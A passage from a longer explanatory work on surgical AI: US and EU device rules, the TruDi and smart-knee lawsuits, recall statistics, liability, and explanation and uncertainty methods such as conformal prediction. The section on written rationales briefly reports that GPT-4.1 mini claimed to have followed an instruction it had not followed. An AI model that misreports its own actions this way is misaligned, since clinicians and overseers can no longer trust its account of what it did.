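Mrs Brandt's surgeon might use an outlining tool that the FDA has authorised, a risk score that the agency has never reviewed, and a gateway that the hospital's own staff set up. These tools may have had very different amounts of testing. If she were injured, the surgeon, the hospital and several companies could each argue that someone else was at fault.

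### How AI devices reach the US market

Most manufacturers of medium-risk devices apply for clearance through the 510(k) route, which compares the new device with a similar one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The company must show that the new device has the same purpose as the predicate and is as safe and effective. For example, a company with an AI tool that outlines liver tumours might choose as its predicate an older program in which radiologists draw the outlines by hand. It might then submit tests on stored scans to show that the AI's outlines match those of experts. The company may not need to test the tool during an operation.

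A Reuters investigation, republished in Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found that FDA rules do not require tests on patients for most AI devices. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St Louis, told Reuters that manufacturers satisfy the rules by citing earlier devices with no AI. He doubts this can ensure that AI devices are safe and effective. Comparison with earlier devices sensibly spares companies from repeating trials whenever they make a small improvement to a familiar product, but it is less informative when the new part is a trained model. For example, a program for drawing by hand has no training data, so comparison with it cannot show how an AI tool will perform on a fatty liver.

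If no suitable predicate exists, a company can ask for De Novo classification, as Smith+Nephew did for TESSA. Later manufacturers can use the new device as a predicate. Persona IQ, an artificial knee from Zimmer Biomet and Canary Medical that records how the patient moves, also took this route. Pennic (2021) reports in *FDA Clears World’s First and Only Smart Knee Implant* that the FDA authorised its tibial extension, the part that fits into the shin bone. The highest-risk devices go through premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

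Developers often want to retrain an AI model after it goes on sale, but a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong.

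For the liver tool, the plan might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, provided the updated model passes a fixed test on scans not used in training. The company could then release that update without another application. If the plan did not include pancreatic tumours, the company would still need a new review before the tool could outline them. The plan covers only the company's own product, but an update could also affect other products. For example, retraining might improve the outlines on average but make them slightly larger, which could cause errors in another company's model that predicts blood loss from tumour size.

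Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the number of AI devices has grown faster than the agency's capacity to examine them. The FDA has authorised at least 1,357 AI devices, twice as many as it had by the end of 2022. In early 2025, about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main technical unit left or lost their jobs, and two former employees said some reviewers' workload had nearly doubled. The US health department responded that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to other products and is still recruiting.

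### When decision support is not a device

Some decision support needs no FDA authorisation at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software from the legal definition of a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
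- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or offers recommendations about them.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA sets out its current interpretation in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), published on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. The guidance is not legally binding, but companies use it to judge whether they need authorisation.

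The condition about images and signals rules out much of the software in surgery. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) counts enhancing an image, measuring it and identifying structures in it as analysis, according to its briefing slides from March. A tool that outlines Mrs Brandt's tumour is therefore a device even if her surgeon checks every line. The Hypotension Prediction Index also fails this condition because it analyses a continuous pressure wave. Software has to meet all four conditions, so a tool that fails this one is still a device even if it explains its results well.

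Whether software counts as a device can depend on how often it receives a measurement. Under the FDA guidance transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a single blood pressure of 120/80 from an authorised device is medical information. Repeated measurements from a monitor can form a pattern, and software that analyses a pattern is a device. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between medical information and patterns. A hospital that replaces a nurse's occasional readings with a live SDC feed could therefore change the legal status of the software that uses them.

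To support independent review by clinicians, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer state the software's purpose, intended users and required inputs, and describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm. The output should also give relevant facts about the patient and identify missing information, such as an unavailable test result. These recommendations apply to complex and proprietary software too. Clinicians do not need to trace the model's calculation, so a risk model with millions of parameters could qualify if the manufacturer explained its data and validation well enough.

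The time available also matters because the FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated suggestion. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because no advice appeared. Both are more likely in an emergency, when there is little time to consider other information. The slides therefore classify software as a device if it analyses a patient's record to detect sepsis and sends an alert, even if it uses no images or continuous signals.

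The FDA regards a single specific answer from software as a directive rather than a recommendation, so software that gives one does not meet the third condition. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example in the guidance is software that estimates the risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. Because this is only an enforcement policy, the FDA could reverse it without a new law.

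Here is how the FDA's examples might apply to Mrs Brandt's tools. The agency has not ruled on these particular cases.

| Tool | Likely treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI outline of the tumour on CT | Regulated device | It analyses an image |
| Warning from the arterial pressure wave | Regulated device | It analyses a continuous signal |
| Sepsis alert on the ward | Regulated device | It gives a specific warning for an urgent decision |
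| Estimated risk of death within 90 days, from diagnoses and blood results | No enforcement of device rules | Her surgeon has time to review it before a planned operation |
| List of guideline options for restarting her blood thinner | Not a device | It offers options and can show their sources |

An exempt tool can still depend on an AI device. The guidance treats a radiologist's report as medical information, so a model that reads "36-millimetre tumour" in the report could be exempt, but a model that measured the tumour from the scan would not be. If the radiologist copied the measurement from an AI tool, a regulated device's mistake could pass into software the FDA has never reviewed. The Cures Act also excludes some software that only transfers data, displays it or converts its format, which could apply to a simple gateway.

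Opinions differ on how strict these rules should be. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA’s revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the law and held back useful software. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report that FDA Commissioner Makary presented the new version as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They consider it unusual that the FDA made such substantial changes without asking for public comment.

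The FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after it issued the new guidance, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Lighter rules may bring helpful tools to patients sooner, but they leave more of the testing to hospitals. That testing matters because, in the sepsis studies, a threshold that suited one hospital would have produced far too many alerts at another.

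### The TruDi reports and lawsuits

TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, which take place near the base of the skull and the carotid arteries that supply the brain. In 2021, about three years after TruDi went on sale, Acclarent, a Johnson & Johnson company, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

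Before the change, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to Reuters. At least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these cases allegedly involved errors in the instrument positions TruDi gave surgeons. In one, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and in another, fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from the patient's nose. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

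Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph, who had a sinus operation in June 2022, alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Donna Fernihough, who had a similar operation with the same surgeon in May 2023, alleges that Acclarent rushed the AI to market and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and a court order prevented its reporters from seeing the supporting material. The surgeon had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent by 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi.

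Acclarent denies the allegations and argues that it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when the events occurred. Integra says "no credible evidence" connects TruDi or its AI to any of the alleged injuries.

The court rulings so far have concerned access to evidence. Before she sued, Ralph asked for permission to question Acclarent under oath, and a trial judge agreed. An appeals court in Fort Worth overturned that order in June 2024. In *In re Acclarent, Inc*, Walker (2024) wrote for the court that the order was an abuse of discretion. According to HarrisMartin's *Texas Appeals Court Denies Petition for Pre-Suit Deposition in Device Case*, Ralph had not shown why she needed the testimony at that stage.

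On 21 September 2026, another Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition over the disclosure of redacted parts of documents in a lawsuit, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ*, an Arabic article about responsibility for errors in medical AI. The article stresses that the court did not find Acclarent at fault or find that its technology had injured anyone. Such documents could still matter because they may show how a company tested its product and what it knew about the product's limits.

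### What incident reports and recalls can show

The FDA's reports cannot show whether TruDi's failure rate rose, because calculating a rate also requires the number of operations. The number of reports per year rose about ninefold, from 2.7 before the change (eight in about three years) to 25 afterwards (100 in about four years). If surgeons had used TruDi 3,000 times a year before the change and 30,000 times a year afterwards, the rate would have fallen slightly, from 0.89 to 0.83 reports per 1,000 operations. If use had stayed the same, the rate would have risen about ninefold.

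The count of reports is also unreliable. Some failures are never reported to the FDA, and several people may report the same one. Staff may also report more problems after hearing that a device is under suspicion.

The reports also cannot show whether AI caused an injury. TruDi depends on registration and tracking as well as AI, so it could show an instrument in the wrong place even if the AI worked perfectly. Alternatively, the AI might have mislabelled the anatomy, or the update that added it might have introduced a fault elsewhere in the software. To find out, investigators would need the scan, the registration and tracking data, the software version and a record of which functions the surgeon was using. Ideally, they would replay the data with the AI switched on and off.

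The wider figures have similar problems. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. Only 115, or about 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. An AI device can fail because of a flat battery, and a report about a wrong reading may not mention the algorithm behind it. In at least 16 reports, Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors allegedly missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to data display problems but declined to explain every case fully. The company has an interest in the result, but it also holds technical data missing from the public reports.

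Incident reports are still useful as warnings. Ten reported injuries, many with similar descriptions, are a good reason to investigate TruDi, even though they do not prove its AI was dangerous.

Recalls are stronger evidence of a problem, because they mean a company has decided to correct or remove a product. Many can be resolved with a software update, so the device does not always leave the hospital. In a research letter published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. Tuoi Tre News reported that 43% of the recalls came less than a year after authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

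The 43% figure is the share of the 182 recalls that happened within a year (about 78), not the share of AI devices recalled in that time. The recalls involved 60 devices, an average of three each. Sixty devices would be about 4% of the 1,357 on the FDA's more recent list, but the true proportion may have been higher because fewer devices had been authorised at the time of the study.

The comparison with other devices also depends on how long each group had been on sale. A device with the same number of recalls every year will have had half of them in its first year if it has been on sale for two years, but only a tenth if it has been on sale for ten. Many AI devices are new, so a larger share of their recalls would tend to fall in the first year even if they were no less safe than older products. Unless the comparison allowed for this, time on sale could explain part of the difference. The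 finding is still a reason for hospitals to watch new AI devices closely in their first year.

### The European rules

European device law covers more decision support than US law. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software with a medical purpose can be a device even if it uses only the patient's record. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa, the lower of two medium-risk classes. It moves to a higher class if a wrong decision could lead to surgery, serious deterioration or death. For class IIa and above, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence. A risk score that is exempt in the United States could therefore need outside assessment in Europe.

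The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, added a duty of human oversight. As originally adopted, it classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be made aware of automation bias. Manufacturers need to check the Act's current text for when and how these duties apply to a particular device.

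To oversee liver navigation effectively, the surgeon would need to know which scan the overlay came from and how accurate it was likely to be. A button that hides the overlay would not be enough without another way to locate the tumour. The US condition on independent review has a similar aim, but enabling a clinician to review a recommendation can help to keep software outside device regulation, whereas Article 14 sets requirements for systems that are already regulated.

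### Who is responsible for a connected system

Authorisation does not settle who is responsible when a patient is harmed. A claim against a surgeon or hospital usually depends on whether they took reasonable care, while a claim against a manufacturer may allege a defective design or inadequate warnings. In either case, the patient generally has to show that the failure contributed to the injury. The details vary between countries and US states, and a court may divide responsibility among several parties.

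The case of Mrs Brandt's old CT, in which the surgeon approved a plan based on an out-of-date scan, shows how difficult this can be. A lawsuit could raise different issues about each party:

| Party | What it controlled | Possible issue |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Approval of the plan and the decision to cut | Whether the surgeon should have compared the plan with the latest radiology report |
| Hospital | Training, procedures and the names of scans in the archive | Whether it had a reliable way to identify the current scan |
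| Maker of the planning software | Design and warnings | Whether the software should have searched for a newer scan |
| Integrator | The link between the archive and the planning software | Whether the link left out the scan's date or failed to show newer scans |

The integrator is whoever connects the products, which may be a contractor, a device maker or the hospital itself. If hospital staff put a wrong label in a gateway's mapping file, the error is the hospital's, even though every product works as its maker intended.

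Asharq Al-Awsat argues that a doctor who makes the final decision is not solely responsible for every earlier fault. To supervise a tool, the doctor has to understand its limits and have the time and authority to reject its advice. The doctor must also check further when the tool's output conflicts with the patient's condition. The newspaper says companies should explain a system's limits and known risks, while hospitals should check that it suits their patients, train staff and monitor its performance. This division of work is sensible, but a court would apply local law to the evidence in each case.

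Contracts and company structures can make it harder to identify the right defendant. Acclarent, for example, has argued that it only distributed TruDi. For the smart knee, Zimmer Biomet's *The first knee to monitor your recovery* (2026) gives Canary Medical's address and names Zimmer as exclusive distributor, and patients have sued both companies and the surgeons who treated them. A connected operating room could involve many more suppliers, so a hospital's contracts should specify who will keep which logs and who will help investigate an injury.

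Responsibility for monitoring is divided too. US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that may involve their devices. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Reporting works best when staff can identify the device that failed. In the old-CT case, every component worked as designed, so staff might see no device failure to report. Device reporting might not cover an exempt risk score.

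No manufacturer can test its product with every combination of archive, scanner, gateway and record system, but each can reasonably be expected to test the connections it advertises and to warn customers about known incompatibilities. The hospital is usually in the best position to monitor the whole system, because only the hospital knows which products and versions it has connected. It should name one person with the authority to investigate problems that cross product boundaries and to disconnect a tool if necessary. That person needs suppliers to give notice of updates, including retraining under a change plan that the FDA has already authorised. Small hospitals that lack the staff for this work could pay an integrator to do it or buy fewer connected tools.

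### Consent and the smart-knee lawsuits

Patients may not know that a device will collect data about them. Steve Russak, a 70-year-old Californian, had a knee replacement in March 2025 and afterwards received text messages from Zimmer Biomet about an app. *‘Smart’ implants are driving up health costs* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a KFF Health News report from November, describes how he then learned that he had a Persona IQ. The implant contains a battery, sensors and a transmitter, and can send data about his walking and knee movement to his clinicians and Zimmer Biomet.

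Russak is suing his surgeon, Zimmer Biomet and Canary Medical. He claims he should have been able to refuse the data collection or the implant. He has dropped allegations of fraud and breach of fiduciary duty against the surgeon, but is still suing over lack of informed consent and on other grounds. Jodi Murphy, another Californian, makes a similar claim against the two companies and her own surgeon. Both companies deny all of Russak's allegations, and Murphy's surgeon denies hers. Russak's surgeon had not yet responded in court when the report appeared. Hearings were due in December 2026 for Russak and February 2027 for Murphy.

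Zimmer's lawyers argue in Murphy's case that the company does not practise medicine and so had no duty to obtain her consent. Surgeons normally explain an operation and ask for the patient's agreement, but they can only explain what they know. Russak alleges that his surgeon had not told earlier patients about the implant's electronics either, and he blames the companies for failing to educate the surgeon.

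The companies may also have been more directly involved. According to Cybernews' *Man shocked after a doctor secretly placed a smart implant transmitting data*, Russak's complaint alleges that a Zimmer representative activated the implant in the operating room while Russak was under anaesthetic. It also alleges that the companies bypassed Zimmer's own procedure, which requires patients to create an account, read about the device and give consent before surgery. If the court accepts these claims, Zimmer will find it harder to present consent as solely the surgeon's concern.

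The two sides also disagree about what the implant does without the patient's permission. Cybernews describes it as continuously collecting data and sending it to Zimmer's servers. Zimmer told KFF Health News that patients must authorise transmission when they set up an account, and Russak has not set his up. Even if Zimmer is right, permission to send data is separate from permission to implant the device. Russak can leave the transmitter unused, but he would need another operation to remove it. He also says compatibility problems recently prevented him from having an MRI scan. According to Zimmer Biomet's patient brochure, people with the implant can have MRI scans under certain conditions.

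A third decision concerns what companies do with the data. Persona IQ works with WalkAI, which compares a patient's recovery with that of similar patients and predicts their walking speed 90 days after surgery. Russak's complaint alleges that the companies used him as an unpaid source of data for WalkAI and their research. A patient might be willing to let a surgeon see their recovery data but not to let a company train a commercial product on it, so a consent form should let them agree to each use separately.

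The case for accepting the implant's drawbacks would be stronger if the data were shown to improve recovery. Zimmer Biomet states in *Persona IQ Symposium*, a page for surgeons, that the movement data "have not been shown to provide any clinical benefit" and are not intended to support clinical decisions. Kevin Bozic, an orthopaedic surgeon at the University of Texas, reviewed the studies that Zimmer provided and found none that compared Persona IQ with a conventional implant. Zimmer points to a survey in which nearly 90% of patients with its joint replacements said they would again choose a device with remote monitoring. The survey suggests that many patients like remote monitoring, but it does not show that the patients in the lawsuits agreed to it.

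Patients may also want to know who gets paid for monitoring. Medicare spent $536 million on remote monitoring of all kinds in 2024, more than double what it spent three years earlier, and Zimmer tells surgeons on its website that they can receive continuing payments for monitoring the knee. Medicare has received no monitoring claims for Russak's implant, so there is no sign his surgeon profited this way.

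## What explanations and uncertainty estimates can show

Under both US and European rules, clinicians should be able to question certain AI recommendations. Suppose a model estimates Mrs Brandt's risk of kidney injury after her liver operation at 14%. Her anaesthetist might ask four questions about that figure, and each needs a different technique to answer.

| Question | Technique | Possible answer |
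|---|---|---|
| What data did the model use? | Provenance records | Yesterday's blood results and the latest CT |
| Which inputs affected the output? | Heat maps for images, Shapley values for records | Her low haemoglobin raised the risk by 3 points |
| How often are such outputs right? | Validation, calibration and conformal prediction | Of past patients given about 14%, 14% had kidney injury |
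| Does she resemble the patients in the tests? | Detection of unfamiliar cases | Few of them had liver surgery after chemotherapy |

*Unveiling the Algorithm*, a review of explainable AI in surgery (Lopes, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025), points out that a perfectly transparent model can still be poorly validated or biased.

### Heat maps on images

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. Software can make one by covering each part of the image in turn and running the model again. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that Mrs Brandt's tumour touches the vein. The probability falls to 50% when a grey square covers the boundary between them, but only to 89% when the square covers her spleen. The software therefore colours the boundary red and the spleen blue. Other methods, such as Grad-CAM, use signals inside the model instead.

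The red patch shows where the relevant information was, but not how the model interpreted it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a dog photograph whose heat map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as its map for "transverse flute". Likewise, the boundary beside Mrs Brandt's vein could be red whether the model concluded that the tumour touched the vein or that it did not.

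A heat map can also misrepresent the model. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. A reader cannot tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it. One check is to scramble the model's learned parameters, which should change the map. With many methods the map barely changes, according to the review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025). The review also reports that different measures of faithfulness disagree, and that a deliberately absurd method called Fake-CAM can outscore leading ones. Part of the difficulty is that covering or altering part of an image creates a picture unlike any in the training data, so a model may react to a grey square itself rather than to the loss of the anatomy it covers.

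Results also depend on the model. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested heat maps by comparing them with marked findings and by covering 256 patches of each image. Every medical vision-language model tested (a language model that also accepts images) failed at least one of three checks, but models built to classify chest X-rays passed all three. A hospital therefore needs test results for the heat maps in the product it is buying, not for the technique in general.

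### Shapley values on records

Shapley values divide a prediction among its inputs. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Suppose a model predicts a 6% risk of kidney injury for the average patient and 14% for Mrs Brandt, because of her low haemoglobin and the length of her planned operation. It would predict 8% given only her haemoglobin and 10% given only the length of the operation.

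The effect of each fact depends on which one the model receives first, so the method averages over both orders:

| Order | Added by haemoglobin | Added by length of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin first | 2 points (6% to 8%) | 6 points (8% to 14%) |
| Length of operation first | 4 points (10% to 14%) | 4 points (6% to 10%) |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 points | 5 points |

The two values add up to 8 points, the whole difference between Mrs Brandt and the average patient. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so software usually estimates the values.

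The values would add up even if the prediction were wrong. If Mrs Brandt's true risk were 30%, the display would still divide 8 points between the two facts. The values also describe the model, not the causes of disease. A sepsis model might assign a large positive value to antibiotics, but stopping them would not make patients safer.

The method also has a technical weakness. To calculate a risk "without" Mrs Brandt's haemoglobin, the software usually substitutes values from other patients, which can create combinations that no real patient has. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) report in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that these unrealistic combinations leave SHAP, a common version of the method, open to deliberate manipulation, and they recommend against using them in the calculation.

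Shapley values can still expose a bad input. In the earlier example of a changed laboratory code, the model replaced Mrs Brandt's haemoglobin of 95 with an average of 135. A line reading "haemoglobin 135, lowers risk by 1 point" would alert an anaesthetist who knew her real result. A display that shows only the three largest contributions, like the one MySurgeryRisk sends to surgeons' phones, might leave that line out.

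### Written rationales

A language model can write a fluent reason for its recommendation, such as "Delay surgery because the patient takes a blood thinner". It generates this reason one likely word at a time, like the rest of its text. The reason is not a log of the calculation that led to the recommendation. If a clinician asks for the reason afterwards, the model works from the patient's record and its earlier answer, and can write a medically sound justification for delaying surgery or for going ahead.

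In the device-gateway tests described earlier, GPT-4.1 mini reported following an instruction that it had not followed, which is a simple case of this mismatch. *Attention Without Grounding* cites work in which medical vision-language models relied on typical anatomy when a scan showed a rare finding, so a rationale could describe what livers usually look like instead of what Mrs Brandt's scan shows.

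Developers can test a rationale by changing the fact it mentions. If a model recommends delaying surgery because the patient takes a blood thinner, they can delete the drug from a copy of the record and run the model again. If it still recommends a delay, the drug was not necessary for the recommendation, and the rationale was at best incomplete. Clinicians at the bedside will find it more useful to treat the rationale as a list of claims to check, whether or not those claims affected the recommendation.

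### The dispute over explanation and accuracy

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models simple enough to inspect instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. An added explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because a perfect match would make the original unnecessary. It can also reproduce the model's outputs while using different inputs. With records and other structured data, she writes, complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones. A short formula also lets a surgeon see what it leaves out, such as frailty, and allow for it.

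Rudin's example of typing errors applies to surgical scores. If staff enter 130 items by hand and get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of patients will have at least one error. With 12 items, the number in the Danish colorectal trial's model, about 11% will. The Hypotension Prediction Index also supports her case, since an ordinary pressure alarm performed about as well as the proprietary formula.

Her argument is harder to apply to surgical video, where the inputs are millions of pixels with no individual meaning. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that simple models cannot adequately represent many real problems. *Stop comparing spells*, which itself favours transparent methods, illustrates the dilemma with two imaginary models that predict cardiac arrest. The transparent model uses five understandable measurements and detects 75% of cases, while the opaque one uses hundreds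 of variables and detects 85%. If 20 patients in 1,000 had an arrest, the opaque model would detect two more of them. But the example omits false alarms, and developers can make any model detect more cases by lowering its threshold. The paper's first response is that such gaps often arise because developers have put too little work into the simpler model.

Simple models do not guarantee understanding either. *No silver bullet* shows that an explanation read directly from a supposedly interpretable model can include many unnecessary factors. A path through a decision tree might check five facts about Mrs Brandt when two were enough to determine the result.

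The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that tested accuracy can justify using a model nobody can explain. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, although their mechanism is unknown. Surgery offers good support for this view, since a randomised trial could test whether the Hypotension Prediction Index prevented kidney injury, which no explanation of the index could have revealed.

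Cinà and colleagues reply that hospitals can use both testing and explanation. Explanations can help developers discard an implausible model before an expensive trial and help users recognise failures after it. They also question the comparison with drugs, because medicine requires specialists to understand complex equipment such as X-ray machines. The comparison is also weakened because a model's inputs can change when a laboratory updates its software, whereas a tablet has the same contents in every hospital. London's argument is therefore strongest for a tool that has passed a trial and whose inputs the hospital continues to monitor, a standard that few surgical AI tools meet.

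Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, because a clinician often cannot tell whether a particular explanation is sensible and falls back on intuition. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* also warns against requiring after-the-fact explanations. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes that paper's term for what such explanations produce, "ersatz understanding".

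Ghassemi thinks explanations are better used to audit whole systems, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a 2018 pneumonia model that relied on signs of which X-ray machine had taken the picture, because one machine served mostly high-risk intensive-care patients. The model performed badly at other sites. An auditor might dismiss one heat map with a bright corner as an oddity, but could discover the shortcut after seeing hundreds like it.

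The best answer to Ghassemi and colleagues is that records differ from images. Cinà and colleagues accept that highlighting a kidney in an image does not prove the model recognised it as a kidney. A blood result, by contrast, has a clear meaning, and a clinician can check it against the patient's condition, as with Mrs Brandt's haemoglobin. For scores calculated from records, it makes sense to start with a simple model and adopt a complex one only if it performs clearly better on the same patients. For video, where a simple model may not exist, hospitals have to rely more on testing.

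### Abstention

A tool can abstain, giving no answer when its uncertainty is too high. Suppose a model judges whether a tumour touches a vein in 1,000 scans and is wrong in 100. Its developers withhold the 200 least certain answers. If 60 of the errors are among them, 40 remain in the other 800, and the error rate falls from 10% to 5%. But if the uncertainty score is unrelated to accuracy, only about 20 of the errors will be among the 200, and the error rate will stay at about 10%. Surgeons also have to judge those 200 scans themselves, and they are likely to include the hardest.

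Developers need to check that a warning signal predicts errors. In *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026), a model's uncertainty separated failed brain-tumour outlines from successful ones with an AUC of 0.843 when the researchers added heavy noise to the images. They have yet to repeat the test on real scans from several hospitals. *What neurosurgeons need to see* (2026) describes software that turns ultrasound during brain surgery into MRI-like images and marks uncertain areas in red. The researchers also tried a plausible second signal, based on the quality of the ultrasound, but left it out of the display because it did not predict the size of the error.

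Estimating a language model's uncertainty requires a different method, such as asking the same question several times and measuring how much the answers differ in meaning. *When to Trust the Answer* (Carlini, Pierantozzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a measure of uncertainty for questions about surgical video. A model can make the same mistake every time, so consistent answers are only weak evidence that it is right.

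### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a range or a cutoff with a known average error rate. Suppose a hospital wants a range for Mrs Brandt's blood loss that will be wrong no more than 10% of the time. It takes 99 past liver operations that the model did not train on, called calibration cases. For each, the score is the gap between predicted and actual blood loss. The hospital sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses this one as the cutoff:

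(99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90th smallest score

If the 90th smallest gap is 250 millilitres and the model predicts that Mrs Brandt will lose 400 millilitres, her range is 150 to 650 millilitres.

The rule works because, if the new patient is comparable to the other 99, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls in the first 90 places 90% of the time, and in those cases her actual blood loss is within the range. This holds even for a poor model, although its ranges will be wide. When the calculation gives a fraction, the hospital rounds up.

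The method can also handle yes-or-no questions. It may return "touches the vein", "does not touch the vein" or both, and a tool can treat "both" as a reason to abstain.

The 90% is an average over comparable cases, not a guarantee for one patient. Suppose 80% of the hospital's patients have healthy livers and their ranges are right 95% of the time, while the other 20% have fatty livers and their ranges are right only 70% of the time. The overall rate is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70, or 90%. The hospital would meet its target, but Mrs Brandt, who has a fatty liver, would be in the group whose ranges are wrong 30% of the time. The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With any one set of 99, the true rate would usually be between about 83% and 95%.

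Distribution shift can break the guarantee. If the hospital starts to accept more complex operations, the old gaps may be too small for the new patients. Staff can watch for this by counting how often the actual loss falls outside the range. If that happens in 25 of the next 100 operations instead of about 10, the hospital needs to recalibrate. An error in one patient's data is harder to notice. Mrs Brandt's range of 150 to 650 millilitres comes from her old CT, and the new one would raise the prediction to 700, above that whole range.

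Surgical uses of the method are recent. In *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory*, Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues (2025) used it to put ranges around the predicted movement of instruments. They believed their study was the first to apply it to surgical guidance.

### A test on gallbladder videos

*When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) examines how an average guarantee works in surgery. The researchers' software decides whether to confirm the critical view of safety in gallbladder removal. They used 1,000 videos of the 90 seconds before the surgeon applied the first clip, with 700 for development and 300 for a single final test. Three experts rated each video, and the majority decided whether the view was sufficient.

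The usual conformal rule sets the cutoff so that software wrongly confirms about 10% of insufficient videos on average. In the final test, it achieved almost exactly that:

| Insufficient videos | Wrongly confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25 of 238 | 10.5% |
| Clear: no expert accepted the view | 17 of 199 | 8.5% |
| Disputed: one of three experts accepted it | 8 of 39 | 20.5% |

The error rate for disputed videos was about twice the target. There were only 39 of these videos, so the 95% confidence interval was wide (9% to 37%), but the researchers had specified this comparison before they obtained the test labels. In five of the eight errors, most of the experts had not accepted that only two structures entered the gallbladder. That criterion is the part of the check most directly linked to cutting the wrong duct.

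More accurate software could make this problem worse. If the total error rate stays fixed at 10%, software that makes fewer mistakes on clear videos can make more on disputed ones. In the development set, 27% of the insufficient videos were disputed. At that share, cutting the error rate on clear videos from 6% to 3% would raise the rate on disputed ones from 21% to 29%. Xiang and colleagues prove this for an idealised family of models, but their evidence from real models is uncertain. In the final test, the less accurate of two models made more errors on disputed videos.

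The proposed solution is a stricter cutoff that must meet the 10% limit separately for disputed videos and several other groups. It wrongly confirmed only two of the 39 disputed videos. However, it confirmed only 10% of sufficient videos on time, down from 35%, so surgeons would seldom receive a confirmation they had earned.

Even with the stricter cutoff, only eight of the 15 confirmations were correct, partly because most of the videos were insufficient. The researchers do not claim that the tool is ready for clinical use.

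Error limits are difficult to certify for small groups of patients. To certify a 10% limit with 90% confidence, a group needs at least 22 calibration cases, even if the software makes no errors on them, because 0.9²² is just under 0.10. A 1% limit requires at least 230 cases. A hospital with 15 past patients like Mrs Brandt could not certify either limit for that group.

### Detecting unfamiliar cases

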